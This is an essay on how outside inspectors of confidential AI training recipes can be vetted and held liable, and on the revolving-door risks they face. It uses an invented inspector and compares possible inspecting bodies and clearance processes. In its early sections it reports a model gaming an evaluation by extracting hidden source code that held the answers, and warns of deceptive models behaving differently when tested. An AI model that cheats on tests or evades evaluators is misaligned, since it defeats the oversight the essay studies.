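# Vetting, liability and revolving-door risk for inspectors of confidential AI training

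## What an inspector of AI training sees and how it can leak

A training recipe is the data, training tasks, reward rules, settings and order of steps that a company (the developer) uses to produce an AI model. Developers usually keep their recipes secret. An inspector is any outsider, whoever their employer is, who receives confidential access to such material to check a developer's claims or its compliance with a rule. Financial auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators have long done comparable work, but in AI the practice is new and voluntary.

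A proposed "tools only" rule, which currently binds no one, would let developers build narrow AI tools, such as a model that reads medical scans, but forbid general-purpose agents that carry out long projects with nobody directing them. Today's inspectors check safety claims instead. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests find no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would catch the reasoning behind an attempt. Checking the first claim means examining what training rewarded, which is already close to the work that a tools-only rule would need.

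### Why testing the finished model falls short

The obvious check is to see whether the finished model can do a long job alone. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tried something like this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust, and a legal limit of, say, 40 hours would have been unenforceable on that evidence.

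A model may also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, warns that a deceptive model that can tell a test from real use could appear benign to evaluators and act differently after release. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt on frontier AI research, and concluded that test scores are enough to justify an investigation but not to decide its outcome. Scher adds that nobody can yet reliably establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

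Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show how the model acquired it. The most direct way to build an agent is agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing long tasks on its own, using tools. The developer places the model in a simulated workplace, sets a goal and lets the model act for many steps. Reward code then scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring courses of action more likely, after which the cycle repeats many times.

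Reinforcement learning leaves fainter traces of its training data than older kinds of training do. In pre-training, a model learns to assign high probability to its training text by minimising −log p(text). It therefore tends to give that text unusually high probability afterwards, which an outsider can measure. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected reward, E[R(output)], over outputs that the model itself generates. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that many of the usual detection methods then lose the signal they depend on.

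Researchers have found partial substitutes for observing the training itself. The experiment in *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted marked material and then checked whether trained models gave a telltale response to a trigger. It used 100 separately trained models for each of two datasets, half of them trained on the marked material in violation of the rules. With the threshold set to wrongly flag no more than about one in ten of the compliant models, the test caught 67% of the violators on one dataset and 60% on the other. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model's reasoning becomes less varied on questions it met during reinforcement learning, which an outsider can detect by asking the same question several times. But the outsider must already have the question, so someone who has never seen the developer's training tasks has little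 to try.

The recipe is more direct evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) restates broad policy goals as rules about models, data and code, where "code" means mainly the model's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings. Scher mentions one possible rule of this type, that computer code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training data. A tools-only rule might likewise ban training tasks that reward more than a fixed number of unsupervised steps, and an inspector could look for such tasks. Finding none would not prove compliance, because a developer could hold something back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes checking 90% of a model's training data as a more realistic aim than checking all of it, because small-scale computing is enough to break a rule about the remainder.

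### What the inspector reads

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the fullest account of the material involved. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the case for them, but its inventory is useful whoever does the work. Adapted to a tools-only rule, it comes to roughly this:

- Task environments, the simulated workplaces in which training happens, together with the goals set there. A browser, an inbox and a goal that takes hundreds of steps would be plain evidence of agent training.
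- Reward code and reward models, which turn the model's conduct into a score. They show whether the developer paid for a good answer or for a finished project.
- Data mixtures: which datasets went in and in what proportions, including worked examples for the model to imitate.
- Run logs, with the model's recorded attempts at tasks, the settings in force and intermediate versions of the model.
- Decision records, which note what the staff saw go wrong and what they changed in response.

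The more closely an inspector examines training, the more they learn about the developer's methods. Apollo points out that to understand recorded attempts, an inspector also has to know the training objective, the batch size and how the developer filters out bad attempts. Current access is narrower than the full list. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), mention source code, training data and intermediate versions, each according to what an evaluation needs. A researcher interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the company's outside assessors can read its internal Slack messages.

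Automating the review would probably reduce the number of people who see a training recipe, but not to zero. Scher favours automated review that reports only whether code breaks the rule and calls in a person when needed, but outsiders would have to confirm that the right review ran every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. Apollo considers a similar arrangement, in which the inspector sends grading instructions and the developer returns scores, and thinks that refining the instructions would almost certainly require some raw data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates code review by human inspectors as feasible within one to two years and not especially difficult technically, and lists the risk to privacy and security as the drawback.

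Rivals would want this material because it would save them experiments. A recipe is typically a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because outsiders do not generally know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Scher notes that many ideas succeed in small trials but fail at scale, and that telling which ones will work takes a great deal of computing power. A working recipe and its decision records would show a rival which ideas survived and which failed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company cannot publish for commercial reasons. Anthropic also used its right to redact confidential passages before publication to remove most of the most informative evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its stated aim was to take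 out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The material does lose value over time, and Apollo proposes that early inspections use old training runs because a leak from one would do much less harm.

### Four risks and one invented inspector

Joan Tully is an invented inspector. In March she examines a developer that sells a model for answering tax questions and describes it as a narrow tool. In the reward code she finds that a tenth of the training tasks have nothing to do with answering questions. In those tasks, the model is given a browser and a company's books, and is rewarded when it files a complete return with no human help. She also finds the method of giving credit for partial progress that makes such long tasks learnable. The same file contains her evidence of a violation and the developer's most valuable secret, which she still knows when a rival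 offers her a job in September.

People tend to think first of deliberate disclosure. Tully might copy the reward code and give it to the rival to improve her offer, or to a journalist in April because she believes the public ought to know. Either way, she would knowingly break her non-disclosure agreement, the contract that limits how she may use or reveal what she learned in confidence. The remedies are to vet her character before she gets access and to deter her with penalties for disclosure. Vetting might include a security clearance, which is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may be given classified information.

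A company and its employees can disagree about what counts as wrongful disclosure. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who were employees, not inspectors, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate an incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, an inspection needs a rule, set in advance, on who may tell the inspector what.

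Information can leak through carelessness or theft without any bad intent on Tully's part. In April she types up notes on the reward design on her own employer's laptop, and a thief breaks into that employer's network and takes them. Her job offer in September plays no part in this leak, and a clean background check would not have prevented it. The useful precautions concern systems and organisations. Apollo describes some secrets as "diffuse", meaning they are valuable only in bulk, as training data usually is. If inspectors work on the developer's own machines and those machines limit how much data can leave, stealing enough to matter becomes impractical. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, describes a step in this direction, with OpenAI supplying on-site devices. Accreditation could also help. An outside body would formally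 recognise that an organisation is competent and independent enough to inspect, and could make good security a condition.

None of that covers what Tully remembers. Residual knowledge is what an inspector remembers and can use after returning every document. Apollo calls the secrets most exposed to it "concentrated", because a few sentences are enough to pass them on, and says no network control can make an evaluator "un-know" one. Some training recipes are short enough to memorize. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) gives the core of one in a single table row: a named algorithm, 300 training steps, eight attempts per question, a learning rate of one millionth, a reward for the task and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. That was a small research experiment, and a leading developer's full recipe is far longer, but the part a rival lacks may be no longer than that row.

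Suppose that Tully takes the job. In November her new team's model keeps failing at long tasks, and she suggests giving credit for partial progress. She may not remember where she got the idea. She copied no files, so a search of her devices would find nothing, and the developer she inspected would struggle to show that she did not think of it herself. Her non-disclosure agreement still applies but is hard to enforce against a suggestion made in a meeting. A cooling-off period, a fixed time after an inspection during which the inspector may not take certain jobs, suits this risk better because training recipes become outdated while she waits.

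Softened findings reveal no secrets, but they harm the public that relied on the inspection. When Tully writes her report in the spring, she can call the tax-filing tasks a violation or an ambiguity that the developer should clear up. The rival trains its models in much the same way, so a strict reading would bind it too, and she may suspect that strict inspectors get fewer job offers. The hope of a job is enough to influence her, even if nobody has approached her yet. She could also be drawn towards a harsher finding, since the rival might welcome one against a competitor. Either incentive gives her a conflict of interest, a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an inspector's findings. Her move in the autumn would be an example of the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between inspecting bodies and the industry they inspect.

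Some outside evaluators already have personal or professional ties to AI developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR, and that a lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it has said that it takes no money from the leading developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the independence rules for accountants METR would probably have to step aside from inspecting Anthropic, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These facts do not show that anyone softened a finding, but they do show how few people there are to choose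 from. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend or a former job at a developer would exclude much of the expertise.

Secrecy rules don't stop an inspector from softening a report, and they can make the softening harder to spot. METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, but readers could not weigh that evidence. If Tully's report were released with the reward code redacted, nobody outside the developer could tell whether "ambiguity" fairly described what she had found.

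## Who could inspect: public institutes, audit firms, nonprofits and academics

Joan Tully could work for a government, an audit firm, a nonprofit or a university. Her employer would determine her pay, which laws apply to her and how easily a developer could remove her. The evidence about each kind of employer comes from safety testing, mainly from agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026.

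### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, test advanced models. Neither began with legal power to enter a developer's offices or demand its files, so they have relied on agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions work with both institutes and with private assessors.

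The British and US government institutes both pay much less than AI developers do. The British institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, and ordinary US federal salaries were capped at just under $200,000 that year. Anthropic was then advertising research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares. An inspector who had just learned how a leading model is trained would be worth even more to a developer.

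Government inspectors can face criminal penalties for leaking secrets. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. These penalties apply even if no contract with the developer mentions them. But a public institute depends on the politicians above it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in the spring of 2026 that the US center was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

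The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can require documents from developers of general-purpose models and can evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the Office to a serious risk, and the Commission may appoint panel members or other outsiders to evaluate a model on its behalf. Panel members must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. EU officials are also bound by treaty to professional secrecy, even after they leave. An inspector enforcing a tools-only rule would want powers much like these, although the Act itself does not ban general-purpose agents.

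### Audit firms and consultancies

A large audit firm has many staff, long experience of handling clients' secrets and enough money to pay damages if one of its people leaks. It is less likely to employ someone who can read reward code and notice the tax-filing tasks that Tully found. One solution is to buy that expertise. Accenture, a consultancy, has a specialist AI unit called Faculty. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to test models, deliberately attack their safeguards and assess whether they behave as their developer intends.

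Consultancies already evaluate AI for business clients, but Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view". They leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. A tools-only inspection would differ even more from these performance evaluations, because it concerns how the developer trained the model.

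Accountants have strict professional duties. In the United States, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine them or bar them from the profession. But those powers cover financial audits. If an accountancy firm sent an inspector to read training logs and she did the job carelessly, the board could not bar her unless a new law extended its powers or created a similar licence for AI. Accountancy firms also tend to sell other services to the companies they check and to those companies' rivals. Anthropic has said that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm with several AI developers as clients would struggle to meet that condition.

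### Nonprofits and specialist evaluators

Most of the outsiders now working inside developers come from small specialist organisations. METR gets most of its funding from donations, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, and the EU AI Office pays it under contract for technical help in assessing how people might lose control of AI. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free model use. Other specialists have commercial interests. Apollo Research markets a monitoring product called Watcher, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is a private company.

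Organisations like these can pay more than civil-service scales allow, but a nonprofit can't offer shares. They have no legal powers over a developer, and their secrecy obligations are mostly contractual. Their access has therefore depended on the terms the developer would accept.

Those terms have become looser. OpenAI says that in 2025 it required outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, approved their publications in advance and offered to pay all of them, though some declined payment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company supplied its most capable internal models, their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

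In October 2026, METR was still publishing work that a developer could have stopped. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. They also doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. These are fairly harsh findings for a review that Anthropic could have suppressed, but a single review cannot show how the company would treat a worse one.

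### Anthropic's terms for six METR staff

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with six people from METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in full. Anthropic gives the six company hardware, desks and access to internal tools and systems, roughly equal to what its own risk assessment team has. It encourages employees to speak to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

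Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models. Architectural details would be damaging if leaked and are usually of little use in assessing risk, so sharing them requires explicit internal approval. Anthropic says it withholds them because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and might accidentally reveal something. METR, for example, has an agreement with OpenAI. METR must also keep the six apart from the rest of its staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

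These exclusions might do little harm under a tools-only rule. Tully found her evidence in the training tasks and the reward code, and neither is among the examples of withheld material. Excluding customer data would matter more if the rule also depended on how customers used the product.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation and must approve publication. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. They may then publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified. METR's team, in the top tier, has the same publication rights as the middle tier and much deeper access.

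METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can remove material in the agreed categories, such as a verbatim reproduction of confidential intellectual property, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to one of them. METR keeps the right to say how much access and information it received. If Anthropic read a category too broadly, readers would find out only if METR told them.

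METR's first major publication from inside the company came from a somewhat different arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews with employees. As METR notes, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, and it redacted most of the key evidence. The October terms describe a much narrower right. How narrow the new categories are in practice will become clear only as METR publishes more under them.

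Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do, so supervisors station examiners permanently inside the largest banks to notice danger before it reaches the public. The comparison is fair about access but not about authority, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR can at least warn the public, which is its main influence, whereas a bank examiner's findings normally stay confidential.

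Anthropic acknowledges that it is doing this voluntarily and says every leading developer should do the same. It eventually wants several evaluators in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is one candidate for wider access. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of further material, and answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. That review took place under the older terms, which included a right of veto.

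### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements that followed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own subject and limits.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest arrangement, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will test Apollo's four claims about subversion, the first of which is that training did not reward it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the team gets selected released and unreleased models, intermediate versions, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding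 is unfavourable.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This restriction could be a serious obstacle for an inspector looking for hidden training tasks. An engineer might mention that a second set of tasks exists, but the inspector would have to find it in the files or get OpenAI to confirm it before reporting it.

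METR will begin with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can test intermediate versions of the model, read the model's recorded attempts at tasks and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Of the four assignments, this one is closest to a tools-only inspection, because the recorded attempts would show whether OpenAI was training the model to work through long projects alone. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

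Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Its staff will work with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and can read the models' unedited reasoning, many records of past runs and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. A more complete assessment should follow in early 2027.

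Goodfire's researchers will study how models work internally to monitor and debug training. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main job is to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he counts the refusal in Goodfire's favour. Inspectors would still have a conflict of interest if the developer might later buy their employer.

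Several safety researchers objected that none of this amounts to what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but thought Altman had not met his pledge.

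OpenAI replied that it expects the relationships to deepen and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review.

A tools-only inspector could work with a narrower brief than an employee's, provided it covered all the training tasks and all the reward code. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI sets the limits of the brief. A developer that wanted to hide agent training would leave it out of the selected data and keep the people working on it off the list of approved colleagues.

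### Academics

University researchers have deep technical knowledge and often have less to gain commercially from a particular developer's success. Developers have mostly used them, and other subject experts, for short, well-defined jobs. When OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, for example, a panel of experts tested their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refused nothing. They then scored how much it would have helped a novice compared with an expert like themselves, which did not require knowing the training recipe.

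A university would be less suited to months of reading reward code. Academics earn far less than developers' researchers, and many of their students go on to work in industry. Academics also advance by publishing, which a long duty of confidentiality would prevent. Their legal duties come mainly from their employment contracts and whatever the developer asks them to sign, and few departments have secure rooms or the money to compensate for a costly leak. Serving on a public panel, such as the EU's, avoids some of these problems because the public body imposes the legal duties and can limit what each expert sees.

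Academics may be more useful in working out how to inspect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards cannot develop from judgments that outsiders can't examine. Open research would help with this. Cotra's objection has less force against a tools-only rule that counted, for example, the unsupervised steps a training task rewards, because two inspectors with the same files should get the same count. Somebody would still have to define a step, which would be a good subject for published research.

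### The dispute over whom to trust

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in the dangers of AI. AI companies and safety officials answer that people who have worked at developers are well placed to judge those developers' models. METR says it tries to remove conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its reports.

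Gyges has no complaint about METR's candour, but objects to its working from a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. One critic can therefore see a group as too hostile to the industry while another sees it as too friendly, and more expertise would satisfy neither. Published rules on who qualifies, applied by someone other than the developer, might do more to address their concerns.

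The alternatives under discussion are not obviously better. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and should reach a consensus among themselves, which leaves out independent inspection. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. That might work for finished models, but reviewing training recipes this way would reveal each developer's secrets to its competitors. A former Trump adviser proposed the well-known programmer John Carmack, but one person could not inspect several developers at once, and his opinion would be hard for anyone else to check.

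### Public or private inspectors

Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide who should inspect advanced AI. They favoured public inspectors where the technology is dangerous, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. They therefore recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical audits, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle tests that need only ordinary use of the model, along with reviews of a company's management and security. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, as it does for nuclear safety.

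By that reasoning, a public body should inspect training recipes, because they are among the most sensitive commercial information and checking them takes weeks of expert work. A public body can also demand files from an unwilling developer, and it doesn't need to keep the developer as a client.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) put more weight on independent auditors outside government. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded a nonprofit to promote such audits, so he advocates for them as well as studying them. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Private bodies can hire faster than governments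 and pay more, and they could check one another's methods. Developers might also speak more freely to an organisation that cannot prosecute them.

Secrecy complicates the case for public inspection, and Stein and colleagues' framework does not settle the problem. A government may want a training recipe for military use, perhaps, or to help a domestic company, so a foreign developer would have good reason to worry. A US institute would also answer to an administration that, according to Curi, prefers the industry to police itself. Private inspectors don't answer to the government, but they depend on the developer, and the four levels of assurance are of little use if the developer can end the audit when it becomes uncomfortable.

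A public body can hold the legal power to inspect without employing all the inspectors. The EU's law already permits the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a tools-only rule could do the same. A public body would appoint the inspectors, demand the files and impose any penalty, while some of the people reading the reward code would come from METR or a similar organisation. The developer could no longer dismiss an inspector whose questions it disliked, though the ties that worry critics would remain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

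### Who chooses the inspector, and who may refuse one

At present, developers choose their own inspectors. Anthropic selected METR, and OpenAI selected its four organisations. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are reasonable checks, but they give OpenAI a veto over who enters. Transluce can take a dispute over the conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which is the last formal step.

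States that admit weapons inspectors can refuse individuals too, under tighter rules. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement, the Agency proposes an inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. If the state objects, then or later, the Agency proposes someone else. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Agency's Board of Governors. Under a later agreement, the Additional Protocol, an inspector counts as approved unless the state objects within three months.

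The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about timing. Its inspectorate sends each state a list of names, and each person counts as accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. The state may remove someone later, but the removal takes effect only after 30 days. Once notified of an inspection, the state cannot remove any approved inspector named to that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the head of the inspectorate refers the matter to the treaty's Executive Council.

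Even a limited right to refuse inspectors can weaken inspections without barring the inspecting body altogether. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced nuclear inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented.

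A developer's right to object to inspectors could draw heavily on these treaties. A public body would keep a list of approved inspectors, and each developer would have perhaps 30 days to object to a name on it, with silence counting as consent. If Tully's brother worked for a rival, the tax developer could reject her and the public body would send someone else. The developer could not wait until March, when her team was due to arrive, to object to the one member who understood reward code. The public body or a court would settle disputes, not the developer's own board.

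Under the treaty model, states can refuse a nuclear or chemical inspector without giving reasons. That is tolerable when the inspectorate has many replacements, but it fits AI badly. METR's website names about 25 technical staff, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI both draw on that small organisation. A developer that could reject people without explanation might quickly exclude most of the qualified inspectors. Developers should therefore have to name a specific conflict or security concern, and the public body should be free to overrule the objection. The table compares the current candidates.

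| Candidate | Expertise | Pay against developers' | Source of money | Legal duties and sanctions | Access today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes | Specialist model testing | Much lower | Taxes | Public-service secrecy rules; US staff risk prison and dismissal for revealing trade secrets | Voluntary, by agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Officials plus up to 60 outside experts | Lower | EU budget | Professional secrecy; panel members declare interests; the Commission can fine developers | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models, including through source code |
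| Audit firms and consultancies | Strong on procedure and security; AI skills often bought in | Varies; usually lower than for top AI researchers | Clients' fees | Contract; accountants' licences cover financial audit | Accenture works with Anthropic on evaluation |
| Nonprofits and specialist evaluators | Strongest record inside developers | Above civil-service scales at best; nonprofits offer no shares | Donations, grants and public contracts; companies also have investors and customers | Mostly contract; no power over developers | Six METR staff at Anthropic; four organisations at OpenAI with narrower scopes |
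| Academics | Deep but specialised; good at developing methods | Far lower | Universities and research grants | Employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements | Short expert tests and reviews; possible appointment through the EU panel |

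## Background checks, security clearances and accreditation

Somebody has to decide before March whether to trust Joan Tully with the tax developer's reward code, whoever employs her. Governments make similar decisions about millions of people through security clearances. They designed clearances mainly to keep state secrets from foreign powers, but a domestic company that can legally hire Tully is the most likely to want what she learns.

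### How a US clearance works

Tully can't apply for a US clearance on her own. According to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors, a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor her. Her post also has to qualify. A training recipe is not normally classified, but the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the criteria that all US agencies use, also cover "sensitive" positions, whose holders could do material harm to national security without seeing classified information. A government that believed a leaked recipe could do such harm could therefore clear inspectors without classifying the recipe.

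Tully then completes a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators, most of them from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare her answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her.

Next, an adjudicator judges the results against 13 guidelines: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. The adjudicator considers the whole person, so a debt matters less if Tully fell into it because she lost her job and is repaying it. The adjudicator normally rejects anyone who refuses to answer truthfully. Any remaining doubt counts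 against Tully, but the adjudicator can approve her on conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

An inspector could contest a refusal, but perhaps not in time to do the job. In July 2026, an administrative judge denied an applicant access over drug use, 21 months after the agency had set out its concerns (Garcia, 2026).

Checks continue after approval. Officials used to reinvestigate people every few years, but at the end of June 2026 the government replaced nearly all of those reviews with continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Automated searches of records now raise an alert after something like an arrest, and officials follow it up. Officials have trouble keeping pace with the alerts. The council's *Supplemental Metrics* (2026) show the backlog of resulting investigations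 growing from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. Even with prompt follow-up, the searches would not detect an inspector having lunch with a recruiter from a rival of the company being inspected.

### How long it takes

If a private evaluator employed Tully, she would probably wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that contractors' initial Top Secret cases now average 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. To be cleared by 1 March, she would have to start by 1 July of the previous year. The wait is longer than the time between her inspection and the rival's job offer.

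The Performance Accountability Council's figure for the whole government is much lower, at about 148 days in early 2026 against a target of 75. It leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. It also includes many military recruits, so ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) describes it as a poor guide for contractors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has found the government's data on waiting times too unreliable to show how many agencies meet their goals. GAO also found that Top Secret waits grew between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, and the council's figures show them falling since.

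Faster vetting methods are arriving. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make many tiny decisions and pass the results to a person. But people still wait for clearance, even for urgent work. In September, the US cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

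About 80% of the people US agencies vet start work before the final decision, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and the most informative records. This shortcut is sensible for many jobs, but not for one that involves reading training recipes. Tully could learn the developer's method for rewarding partial progress in her first week, and she would still know it if she were rejected five months later.

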